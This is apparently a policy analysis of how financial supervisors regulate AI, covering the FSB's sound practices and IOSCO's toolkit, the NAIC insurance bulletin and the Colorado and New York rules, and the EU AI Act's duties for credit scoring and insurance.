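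Suppose a company's agent may pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 at a time. If the agent tries to pay $80,000, or to pay anyone who isn't approved, the checkpoint blocks the payment and records the attempt. This control is much stronger than asking an employee to approve hundreds of payments a day. But if the agent misreads an invoice and pays an approved supplier $40,000 instead of $4,000, the payment goes through because it is within the limits. The checkpoint only limits the agent's authority, so the firm still needs another way to check whether the agent is using that authority well.

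Firms have tried the framework in payments and treasury work, wealth management, compliance reviews and client advice. These trials show that firms can build it for several kinds of work, but not how many harmful actions it would stop.

### IOSCO's questions for supervisors

IOSCO's 2021 guidance covered what firms should do, while its AI toolkit of 25 May 2026 is for the supervisors who examine them and includes sample questions and indicators. A securities supervisor with a small staff and no AI specialist may find the toolkit more useful than another list of principles, because its examiners may know that firms should test their models but not what to ask about the tests.

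Answers to an examiner's questions describe how a firm is organised, while indicators give the examiner figures to compare with last year's or with another firm's. To take two invented examples, an examiner might ask an asset manager who can stop its trading model and get a name, while an indicator might be the number of times somebody stopped the model in the past year. That number can mislead, because a firm that never stopped its model may have an excellent model or may have nobody watching it.

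IOSCO is following the toolkit with a review of what firms do, and has prepared a survey for it. The survey could show whether practice has changed since 2021, although it would rely on firms' descriptions of themselves. The Central Bank of Ireland announced both the toolkit and the survey on its website, which is one of the ordinary ways an international text reaches national firms.

### The FSB's 12 practices

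The FSB published its draft on 10 June 2026, 16 days after IOSCO's toolkit. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes 12 practices for all types of financial institutions, four on how a firm governs AI as a whole and eight on how it handles a particular system. In the table, an invented bank applies them to a rented chatbot that answers questions about mortgages. The last column shows which of the four parts of MAS's draft is closest to each practice.

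| FSB practice | What the bank does | Part of MAS's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the board and senior managers | Decides whether customers should get mortgage answers from AI at all | Oversight |
| Risk framework and policies | Brings the chatbot under a written policy on AI | Risk management systems |
| Clear responsibilities | Names a manager who answers for it | Oversight |
| Learning and adaptation | Trains staff to recognise its typical mistakes | Skills and capacity |
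| Materiality and risk assessment | Rates it above an internal search tool, because customers rely on it | Risk management systems |
| Selection | Compares it with a simpler menu of fixed answers | Life cycle controls |
| Data governance | Keeps the documents it draws on up to date | Life cycle controls |
| Explainability | Makes it link to its sources, since nobody can fully explain its wording | Life cycle controls |
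| Performance | Tests it on old questions and samples its new answers | Life cycle controls |
| Human oversight | Sends customers who have missed payments to an employee | Life cycle controls |
| Cyber and technology risk | Has testers try to extract other customers' data | Life cycle controls |
| Outside suppliers | Plans for the day the developer withdraws the model | Life cycle controls |

The FSB allows a small firm, or one that uses AI only for minor tasks, to apply only the relevant practices or adapt them. A firm can choose a more explainable system if that is appropriate and feasible, or else put other controls around one it can't explain. The second option is sensible for a chatbot, where the choice may be between an opaque model and no chatbot, but it is harder to accept for a loan refusal, where the customer might reasonably want a reason.

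The FSB also asks firms to consider the risks of *not* using AI, such as failing to detect fraud. Supervisors usually warn firms about the risks of what they do, although Japan's supervisor had made a similar point in a discussion paper in March 2025.

The FSB's 12 practices do not include fairness or ethics, which were half of Singapore's headings in 2018. The FSB's job is to protect financial stability. A model that treats one group of borrowers unfairly can do serious harm without threatening any bank, so a supervisor that copied only the FSB's list could end up with little guidance on unfair treatment.

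### A menu, by the FSB's own account

The FSB calls the practices a "menu" and says in the draft that it does not intend them to set an international standard, impose a prescriptive approach or influence which AI technology a firm adopts. They are not exhaustive, and a firm that follows them must still comply with local law. The FSB still says that boards and senior managers are "strongly encouraged" to refer to them.

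Another limit is that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of frontier models, the most capable ones available, although some of the practices would help firms respond, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The FSB published the text two months after Mythos, and the leader of its work on the text mentioned "recent developments in frontier AI models" when presenting it, but only to describe how quickly the technology changes (FinTech Global, *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector*, 2026). A bank that follows the practices might rehearse an attack by criminals who use such a model. But none of the 12 practices covers how the developer tests the model or decides to release it, because all of them are for financial firms.

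The FSB allowed only six weeks for comments and wanted to deliver the final report to the G20 during the American presidency in 2026. The report came out in October under the same title. On 16 October the Bank of Japan posted a notice about it, *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026).

### Did the FSB copy Singapore?

Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, presented Singapore's draft guidelines in November 2025, in an announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). She also led the FSB group that wrote the 12 practices. Singapore's draft came out almost seven months before the FSB's, so the group had plenty of time to use it. Each of the 12 practices has a close counterpart in one of the four parts of Singapore's draft.

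The FSB says it built on the work of national authorities. In one footnote, it cites texts from Singapore, Hong Kong, Japan, Switzerland and Canada as examples to support a general remark that authorities want strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management. The Singapore text dates from 2024, before the draft guidelines. The FSB's drafters therefore knew what these supervisors had written, but the footnote doesn't show which ideas they took from whom.

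The two texts would probably have looked alike even if Ho had worked on only one of them. Any supervisor considering a rented chatbot will think of data, testing, human oversight and the supplier. Much of this list also follows the older practice of checking banks' models. The Japanese text in the footnote is from 2021, so it is very likely the set of principles that was based on the American guidance.

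If so, some of the American approach of 2011 reached the FSB through Tokyo and perhaps other capitals, and the FSB published it less than two months after the American agencies withdrew the original. The FSB committee behind the work had an American chair, Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, which had just left generative and agentic AI out of its own guidance. Because the FSB's practices create no obligations, this is less of a contradiction than it looks.

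The shared vocabulary also doesn't settle whether the FSB drew on Singapore's text. Both MAS and the FSB ask firms to assess "materiality", roughly how much a system matters, but so do the Bank of England and the American agencies. The FSB also left out the separate practice on fairness that MAS had kept in its own draft. If Ho's group started from the Singapore text, it changed the text to suit the FSB.

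Singapore most likely influenced what the FSB emphasised and how it arranged the list, while most of the content probably came from ideas that supervisors already shared. The case for copying would be much stronger if a leaked early draft followed Singapore's sentences, or if the FSB's text included a detail that made sense only in Singapore, like the Mexican references in Venezuela's blacklist.

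### The way back to national supervisors

Influence also runs in the other direction. When MAS issued its final guidelines, it noted that "financial regulators and international bodies" were highlighting the need to manage AI risks, Tan reported. One of those bodies was the FSB, and a MAS official had led its work on the subject. This isn't improper, and an official who has just spent months on the subject is a natural choice to lead an international group. But it means that the views of MAS and the FSB are not independent. A supervisor who helps to write the global text can later cite it when firms ask why the local rules are necessary.

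Supervisors who had no part in writing the report can use it the same way, and their use of it is a better test of whether it spreads, but nobody has good evidence on this yet. In a notice like the Bank of Japan's, a supervisor tells firms that the report exists without requiring them to do anything. The OCC published its framework for examiners less than three weeks after that notice. It had been able to read the FSB's draft since June, but it also had its own long experience with model risk to draw on.

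A country with no earlier guidance on AI would be more informative. If its supervisor published the same 12 practices in the same order during 2027, copying would be hard to doubt. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators mostly from developing countries, could help to spread the practices. It commented on the draft, according to the FSB's (2026) list of responses.

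Law firms may bring the practices to banks before supervisors do. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) told clients in August that the practices combine expectations already emerging among major regulators and are likely to influence supervision. It suggested that firms compare their arrangements with the FSB's list and keep a central inventory of their AI. A bank that takes this advice changes its procedures because it expects supervisors to converge, even if they never do. If enough banks do the same, they will have little reason to object to a supervisor that later adopts the list, because they will already follow it.

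### Firms prefer principles to detailed rules

Industry groups welcomed both texts, provided the texts stayed flexible. The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI (ASIFMA (2026)), and GFMA (2026) welcomed the FSB's draft in a letter to Bowman and Ho. MAS reported "strong support" in its consultation for an approach based on principles and proportionate to risk. In effect, firms were asking MAS not to prescribe the same detailed steps for everyone.

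Supervisors have a reasonable case for proportionate guidelines. A fixed test for chatbots might be out of date before the guidelines took effect, and an insurer that uses AI only to summarise documents should not need the same procedures as a bank whose AI agents move money. But each firm first decides for itself what "proportionate" means. Two banks could run the same chatbot, one testing it monthly and the other only at launch, and both could say they follow the FSB's practice on performance.

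The FSB's practices are optional, but any national supervisor may turn one into guidance, or into a binding rule if its powers allow, and send examiners to check that firms follow it. MAS already expects firms in Singapore to do much of what the FSB only suggests, and its examiners can start checking from October 2027.

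## The US insurance regulators' AI bulletin

State supervisors, rather than a federal agency, oversee American insurers. In December 2023, all fifty had the same short text on AI to adopt, change or ignore. The states are easier to compare than countries because they share an industry and a drafting body, and each decides for itself.

### A template with blanks

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which also wrote the model law on data security, drafted the AI bulletin. The bulletin is a letter of guidance that each supervisor can sign and send to insurers, while NAIC's other model texts include binding rules and laws for legislatures to pass.

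Officials from 15 states drafted the bulletin and put three versions out for comment, according to Carlton Fields' *In the Big Top Spotlight*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* reports that when the regulators approved it, Maryland's commissioner, Kathleen Birrane, told her colleagues, "It will go to each of the individual states to consider."

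The template, NAIC (2023), has brackets where each state fills in its name and statute numbers. It relies on five kinds of existing law, covering unfair trade practices, claims handling, corporate governance reports, property and casualty rates, and examinations of how insurers treat customers. A commissioner whose state has these laws can therefore adopt it without new legislation.

### What an insurer should have on file

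Suppose an insurer rents a model that estimates car repair costs from photographs of the damage. Under the bulletin, the insurer should have a written programme for all the AI that makes or supports its regulated decisions, run by senior managers who answer to the board. It should keep an inventory of its models, document how it uses each one, and check the data for errors and bias. It should also tell customers that it uses AI.

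The insurer should also watch for drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions no longer match the data a model learned from. If carmakers started putting expensive sensors in bumpers, the repair model would keep estimating the price of bumpers without them, and customers would be paid too little for repairs.

Under the bulletin, an insurer should check before signing a contract that the supplier's model will meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer. The contract should provide for audits and require the supplier to cooperate with supervisors, but only "where appropriate and available", so a supplier with enough bargaining power can refuse these terms.

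If drivers complain about low payouts, an examiner may ask for the programme, the inventory, the test results, the supplier's contract and details of the data. Insurers can expect these questions even if they have no written programme.

The bulletin is much less strict about measurement. The laws behind it forbid decisions that are inaccurate, arbitrary or unfairly discriminatory, but the NAIC set no limit on error rates or on the gap between groups. The bulletin lists validation among the subjects a programme should address, and only "encourages" tests for bias. How strict an insurer's controls should be depends on its own assessment of the risk, which gives it an incentive to rate risks too low.

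### One state short of half

The adoption dates come from the NAIC's reference list, NAIC (2026).

| Date | Months after the model bulletin | States that had adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| End of February 2024 | 3 | 4 |
| End of April 2024 | 5 | 11 |
| End of June 2024 | 7 | 12 |
| End of September 2024 | 10 | 16 |
| End of December 2024 | 13 | 20 |
| End of March 2025 | 16 | 23 |
| End of December 2025 | 25 | 24 |
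| 1 May 2026 | 29 | 24 |

After 29 months, 24 states had adopted the bulletin, one short of half. The District of Columbia has adopted it too, which makes 25 of 51, still just under half. None of the four most populous states has adopted it, and only a little over a third of Americans live in the 24 states that have.

Alaska adopted the bulletin first, 59 days after the NAIC approved it. Twenty supervisors had adopted it within 13 months, and only four more did so in the following 16. Adoption started faster than usual, probably because supervisors had already spent the drafting period persuading each other. For the same reason, the adoption dates are poor evidence that one state's choice influenced another's.

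The NAIC's count of states that have adopted the bulletin also includes those that altered it. Its representative said about half of the states had adopted the bulletin "in full or in part" (Hilton, *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*, 2026). Connecticut, for example, added a yearly certification to the NAIC text (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024).

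California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own texts on the subject. If these count, half of the states had some text by 5 February 2025, 14 months after the model bulletin. But three of the four texts are older than the bulletin, so this figure measures how many states had acted rather than how many had copied it. In 2026 Texas issued a new bulletin that draws on the NAIC's AI principles, according to ResourcePro's *Texas TDI Issues New AI Bulletin*. Counting that as adoption would bring the number of adopters to 25.

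The NAIC's model law on data security needed a vote in each legislature and took six years or more to reach about half of the states. Avoiding the legislatures with the AI bulletin evidently saved a lot of time, although the data security law also required more of insurers, which may explain part of the difference.

### Colorado's missing test

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data, or models built on it. Such data includes credit scores, shopping habits, home ownership and readings from devices in customers' cars. The state's supervisor set out to apply the law through two rules, one on governance and one on testing. The law is separate from Colorado's general AI statute.

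Colorado's governance rule has bound life insurers since November 2023. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended it to car and health insurers. Much of the rule resembles the NAIC bulletin, including the inventory, the monitoring for drift and the insurer's responsibility for what its suppliers do. But insurers must comply with the rule, and an officer must either sign a yearly report confirming this or submit a plan to fix the problem. Penalties range from fines to the loss of the insurer's licence. When a model informs a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment, a medical provider acting for the insurer must be ultimately responsible for the decision.

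The testing rule would have added numerical thresholds. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's 2023 *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, a life insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare the approval rates of Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with those of white applicants. It could adjust for age, gender, smoking and the type and size of the policy. It would have to investigate further only if a gap was at least five percentage points and statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20.

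These invented insurers show how the thresholds work, leaving out the adjustments for age and other factors.

| Insurer | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Significant? | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 1,680 of 2,000 (84%) | 6 points | Yes | Investigate |
| B | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 1,740 of 2,000 (87%) | 3 points | Yes | Stop |
| C | 270 of 300 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 10 points | No | Stop |

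Insurer C has the widest gap but can stop testing, because with only 30 Black applicants, chance would produce a gap like that about one time in ten. A similar test applied to prices, with a threshold of 5% above the average premium per $1,000 of cover.

Insurer A would then have to find which data caused the gap. It would run two statistical models of its approvals, one with estimated race and one without, and compare the weight of each item of outside data in the two. If credit scores had less weight in the model that included race, part of their influence on approvals had come from their link with race. Under the draft, *any* difference in an item's weight would count as unfair discrimination that the insurer must fix. Adding a variable to a model like this almost always changes the other weights a little, so nearly every item of outside data that reached this stage would have failed.

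The first test results were due on 1 April 2024, but the Colorado Division of Insurance never adopted the testing rule. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), it therefore told life insurers to leave the description of their tests out of their 2024 and 2025 reports. In June 2026 it extended the waiver to car and health insurers and removed the end date, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. Insurers' officers sign statements about how their companies guard against discrimination, but more than five years after the law passed, the state still has not told them how to measure it.

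### New York's three steps

New York's Department of Financial Services issued its own guidance, a circular letter on underwriting and pricing, in July 2024. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) describes a three-step assessment.

The insurer first checks whether its data or AI has a disproportionate effect on any legally protected group, not only racial ones. It may choose among several measures, including the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. Insurer A's ratio would be 84 ÷ 90, or 0.93. If the insurer finds a disproportionate effect, it then looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for it. If it finds none, it must change the system and start again.

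An insurer with a good reason must still search for a less discriminatory method that meets its business needs. Suppose insurer A finds that applicants' records of paying past premiums predict risk about as well as credit scores do, and that using them reduces the gap from six points to two. It must switch to payment records and repeat the assessment. An insurer that finds no alternative may use its original method but must search again at least once a year.

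This letter does require measurement, but insurers do it themselves and the department sees the results only if it asks. The letter also calls for "effective challenge", the central idea of the 2011 American guidance on banks' models. Insurers' contracts with suppliers must include audit rights, and the letter omits the NAIC's escape clause. The letter has no compliance date, and the department's staff did not provide one when asked.

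| | NAIC bulletin | Colorado's rules | New York's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance | Statute and binding rule | Guidance |
| Scope | All insurers and all regulated decisions | Life, car and health insurers that use outside consumer data | Underwriting and pricing |
| What insurers must measure | Nothing specific | Racial gaps, once a testing rule exists | Gaps between protected groups |
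| States that have adopted it or copied it | 24 | None known | None known |

Colorado and New York both use an unusual phrase, "external consumer data and information sources". New York used it in a 2019 letter on life insurance, before Colorado passed its law, so Colorado probably took it from New York. New York did not adopt Colorado's thresholds.

### Did the weaker text spread because it was weaker?

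The NAIC bulletin was adopted 24 times and the Colorado and New York texts never, which fits the idea that a text spreads further if it requires less. But there are only three texts, and they differ in other ways. The most serious rival explanation is that the bulletin spread because the NAIC issued it with blanks to fill in and the approval of other supervisors, while Colorado and New York each wrote for one state.

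The need for legislation could explain why no one copied Colorado, but it can't explain New York's result, because a supervisor can issue a circular letter as easily as a bulletin. Timing doesn't explain much either. Colorado's governance rule took effect 20 days before the NAIC approved its bulletin. New York's letter was later, but 12 of the 24 states adopted the bulletin after the letter came out. Those states had a real choice because the letter does not follow the NAIC text, as the law firm Locke Lord noted.

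Cost probably mattered. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, expected Colorado's extended governance rule to require a "significant compliance lift" from car and health insurers, and a testing rule would have added statistical work for insurers and the state. Industry opposition may have mattered too. But both explanations are hard to separate from the weakness of the text, because a text that requires little costs little to follow and gives insurers little to oppose.

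Colorado's governance and testing rules make a fairer comparison, because the same supervisor drafted both under the same law. It finished the governance rule and extended it to two more kinds of insurance, but the testing rule has been stuck since 2023. The NAIC's backing can't explain that difference. In its waivers, the supervisor has not explained the delay, so the cause could be opposition from insurers, the technical faults in the draft, or both.

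Connecticut is proposing ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, and insurers would need a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). If other states copy that proposal as readily as they copied the bulletin, cost and opposition will look less important to whether states copy a rule.

### A questionnaire for examiners

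The NAIC has since worked on helping examiners use the powers the bulletin describes. Its *AI Systems Evaluation Regulator Tool* has four optional parts, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of high-risk models, and the data.

The NAIC began piloting its AI evaluation tool in March 2026 despite industry resistance reported the previous December (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Twelve states took part. Some used the tool in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out as a separate questionnaire (minutes in NAIC, 2026). The supervisors planned two more rounds of public comment before voting on a final version at their autumn meeting (PYMNTS, *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*).

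The regulators revised the tool, now called NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, in September, partly in response to the pilot. According to the summary of changes, examiners now explicitly ask for an inventory of models and an account of how the insurer oversees models from other companies. When insurers cite a document, examiners also want the page number, which makes it harder to answer with a general assurance. The new version defines agentic AI as well.

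If the examiner has not set a threshold, an insurer may still decide which models are important enough to report. It must disclose the threshold it used, so the examiner can at least see if it reported only three models because its threshold was very high.

There is little evidence yet of what insurers have changed. In August 2026 Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers' financial strength, told the supervisors that insurers most consistently answered questions about governance by saying that a human is in the loop. He had heard this mostly in conversation and had not seen much written documentation, although the NAIC had told insurers more than two and a half years earlier to put their programmes in writing. AM Best does not collect such documents systematically, so this is his impression rather than a survey result. He suggested asking for an example of a person who had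 challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process, which an insurer would find harder to invent than a policy.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) saw no significant enforcement in the states that had adopted the bulletin by May 2025. No later case is known, and the pilot states do not appear to have published any findings about insurers. In the quickest states, the bulletin took effect within weeks of publication, but there is still no known date of first enforcement.

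A model law would give supervisors more to enforce. In 2025 an NAIC working group asked for views on whether to write one. According to Mondaq, some insurers and trade groups replied that existing law already covered unfair practices, and several respondents urged the group to work on the evaluation tool instead. The group went on to develop the tool, and no model law on AI has followed.

### Insurance supervisors abroad

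In July 2025, the IAIS published a paper on supervising AI that explained how its existing core principles apply, without adding new ones. A month later, the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued an opinion on AI governance that did much the same with EU insurance law. The opinion covers systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, which excludes those used to price life and health insurance. Both texts cover governance, data, fairness, explainability and human oversight, and both let insurers adjust their controls to the risk. The NAIC had used the same method 19 months before the IAIS paper, but the resemblance is weak evidence of copying because supervisors who want to act without new legislation have few other methods available.

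## The EU AI Act in banks and insurers

EIOPA wrote its opinion around the EU's AI Act, a general AI law that the European Parliament and the EU's governments adopted in 2024. The Act applies directly to banks and insurers, as it does to hospitals and employers, and no supervisor has to adopt it first. Almada (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, treats the Act as a form of product-safety law. A company that makes a credit-scoring model has to show that the model meets certain requirements, as a lift manufacturer does for its lifts. Bank supervisors are more used to assessing banks than to certifying the tools that banks use.

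### Which financial systems count as high-risk

The Act sorts AI mainly by how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and attaches detailed duties to a list of high-risk uses. For some other systems it requires only openness, so a bank must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining AI, such as a tool that summarises meetings, carries almost no duties. General-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have separate rules.

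artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* lists two high-risk uses that are specific to finance. One is evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except to detect financial fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The table applies the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) and the examples on its page *Essential Services*.

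| What the system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores people who apply for a mortgage or consumer loan | Yes | Access to credit is an essential service |
| Produces scores that a credit agency shares with lenders | Yes | The agency need not make the decision itself |
| Sets the interest rate, using a score from another system | No | Pricing a loan is not on the list |
| Scores the borrower and sets the rate in one process | Yes | The process includes scoring |
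| Spots forged payslips | No | Fraud detection is exempt |
| Watches existing loans for signs of default | No | The bank has already granted the credit |
| Decides who may borrow against their shares to invest | No | This credit is not an essential service |
| Decides whether to offer someone life insurance, and at what price | Yes | Both steps are on the list |
| Checks whether a health insurer should pay a claim | No | Paying claims is neither risk assessment nor pricing |

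Some systems outside the high-risk class matter a great deal to customers. A borrower charged 16% instead of 8% on €10,000 pays about €800 more in the first year, but the system that set the rate is not high-risk if a separate system produced the score. A lender could keep the two systems apart so that the one setting rates stays outside the class. Health claims are a similar case, and the Commission's draft is looser on them than Colorado's rule on refusals of treatment. Car insurance, home insurance and loans to companies are not on the list at all.

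Many of the models banks use to calculate capital for household loans could still be high-risk, because the capital rules require banks to use their internal estimates in lending decisions too. The Commission's draft treats a system with both purposes as high-risk, but only its role in lending has to meet the Act's requirements.

### One lender's duties

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own AI model to score applicants for personal loans is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

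The lender begins with risk management. It works out whom the model could harm, such as recent migrants with short credit histories, then reduces those risks and tests the result. It has to repeat this throughout the model's life.

Next, the lender checks that its data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If self-employed people make up 15% of applicants but only 3% of the past borrowers in the data, the model may score them inaccurately. The lender may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias only if other data would not work, and it must delete the sensitive data afterwards. Unlike Colorado's draft testing rule, the Act sets no threshold for a gap between groups.

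The lender also has to design the model so that it automatically logs what it does and so that a person can understand, override or stop it. An examiner can use the logs to reconstruct why the model rejected a particular applicant, even if the lender has since changed the model.

The system must pass a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, before launch. For credit scoring, the lender does this check itself, without an outside body. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (also used on toys and kettles) and registers the system in an EU database. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists these steps among the provider's duties.

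As a deployer, the lender must also assess how the model could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it, including who is affected, what could go wrong and how staff will respond, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. Once the model is running, the lender must give trained staff the authority to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used. If the lender has reason to think the model presents a serious enough risk, it must stop using the model and inform the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the model's part in the decision.

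If the lender buys a finished scoring system instead, the seller has the provider's duties and the lender keeps only the deployer's.

The Act classifies AI systems that score individuals for credit as high-risk, so the lender does not rate the risk itself, as it would under the Singapore, OCC and NAIC texts. But the lender still certifies its own compliance, so it has an incentive to be lenient when it does.

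### Work left to the financial sector

Lawmakers knew that banks already had detailed rules on governance, so they let those rules satisfy some of the Act's duties.

| Duty under the Act | What a bank can rely on |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Banking rules on governance, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reports |
| Monitoring the system as a deployer | Banking rules on governance |
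| Keeping logs and technical documents | The records it already keeps under financial law |
| Monitoring the system as a provider | Its existing monitoring, if this protects people equally well |
| Data quality, human oversight, conformity assessment, registration | No general substitute |

The fourth row comes from the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*. A bank that already records each model's design and tests can therefore build on that file. It still has to add whatever is missing, such as an analysis of how the model affects rejected applicants.

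The Act also makes financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its rules on high-risk AI systems directly connected with financial services at the firms they already oversee. In this role they are "market surveillance authorities", the usual EU term for bodies that police products. A member state may choose another body if it ensures coordination. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, national supervisors of banks in the euro area's joint supervision system should report any relevant information to the ECB.

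In their new role, supervisors can demand full access to the data a provider used to train and test a high-risk system, if they need it for their work. They can also obtain the source code, but only if it is necessary and other tests have failed to settle the question. With data from many lenders, a supervisor could look for patterns that are not visible in any single bank's file, as in the German study of internal models, but it would need staff who could analyse the data.

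The Act also gives supervisors the new task of judging whether a model respects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. An examiner who looks only at solvency has no reason to object to a model that rejects every applicant from a poor district. Bodies that enforce those rights can ask the supervisor for the lender's documents.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for the EU's banks, compared the Act with banking and payments law and published a summary on 21 November 2025. It found no significant contradictions, according to Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions*. The EBA considered the two sets of rules complementary and thought banking law already provided a comprehensive framework for managing risk. Banks might need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules, but the EBA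 saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones.

Finding no contradictions is a modest result, because two compatible laws can still require two files on the same model. Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services* makes this objection, and adds that it can be unclear whether a statistical technique counts as AI when a bank combines it with automated decisions. Many credit scorecards are simple formulas with fixed weights, and a cautious bank may treat them all as high-risk to avoid a dispute.

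### A delay of 16 months

The EU planned to phase in the Act between 2025 and 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes in the digital omnibus package, which became law in 2026 as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

| Part of the Act | Start date as enacted in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | In force |
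| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Telling people that they are talking to AI | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| Credit scoring, life and health insurance | 2 August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The Commission originally wanted the duties for uses such as credit scoring to start six months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than 2 December 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. A lender would not have known its deadline until the Commission made that announcement. In March 2026 the Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for a position with fixed dates, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. The final law set the start date at 2 December 2027, the latest date in the Commission's proposal.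 The law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before lenders would otherwise have had to comply.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay. The first was that technical standards were late. The Act requires "sufficiently representative" data, for instance, but an engineer needs to know which groups to compare and how. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards were still not ready in July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) noted that the postponement would give the standards committee time to publish them.

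The other reason was that member states had been slow to set up their national authorities, which the Act required them to name by 2 August 2025. The authorities received their enforcement powers a year later, but a country can use those powers only once it has an authority. Finance should be easier than most sectors, because the supervisor already exists and knows the firms. It still needs a legal mandate from its own country and staff who can test AI.

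The Commission was late with its guidance as well. It published draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, 11 weeks before the original deadline, and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A lender that had waited to learn whether its pricing system was covered would have had little time to prepare.

The supervisors' own texts do not always take effect before the Act. Singapore's first deadline falls about eight weeks before the Act's duties start to apply to European lenders, but its deadline for testing and other controls falls ten months after that.

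### Power over the companies that build models

The Act covers some companies that bank supervisors have struggled to oversee. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give useful information to the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office.

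When a bank rents a general-purpose model from an AI developer to help assess loan applications, the Commission and the bank's supervisor have very different powers over that developer.

| Action | The Commission | The bank's supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Get documents | Demands them from the developer | Demands them from the bank, which may depend on its contract |
| Test | Evaluates the model itself, if necessary with access to its code | Examines the bank's system |
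| Stop a danger | Can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine it for refusing | Can make the bank stop using the model |
| Fine | Up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines the bank |

The right-hand column shows the supervisor's usual position. DORA gives EU authorities some direct oversight of the technology suppliers they designate as critical, but not of every AI developer that sells to a bank.

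The Act improves the supervisor's position in two ways. If the bank counts as the provider of the loan system, it and the developer must agree in writing on what information and technical access the bank will get. In the 2026 changes, lawmakers made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. And if the supervisor, while investigating the loan system, cannot get the information it needs about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it.

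For example, the supervisor might find that the loan system gives lower scores to applicants who write in imperfect German. The bank can show which instructions it gave the model but not how the developer trained it. Under banking law alone, the supervisor might have to choose between accepting a partial answer and telling the bank to stop using the system. With the AI Office's help, it could find out whether the fault lies in the bank's instructions or in the model, which other banks may also be using.

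The division of work becomes more complicated if the developer sells a finished credit-scoring system based on its own model. The AI Office then supervises the developer as the system's provider and can inspect its premises in the EU and impose fines. The financial supervisor remains responsible for the bank that uses the system. If a borrower suffers discrimination, both authorities may have to investigate, and each will see only part of the problem at first. A bank that builds everything itself deals with one enforcer, because lawmakers left financial supervisors in charge of systems that financial firms provide for their own services.

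The Commission's powers over models have limits. It can examine whether a developer has properly assessed the danger that its model will help criminals attack banks, but it does not license the developer or keep examiners inside the company, as bank supervisors often do at the largest banks. It has had these enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how well it uses them.

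### New rights or repeated duties

The argument that the Act mostly duplicates existing law is strongest for large banks. They already document, test and monitor their credit models, and their supervisors can punish serious failings. Data protection law already restricts fully automated decisions.

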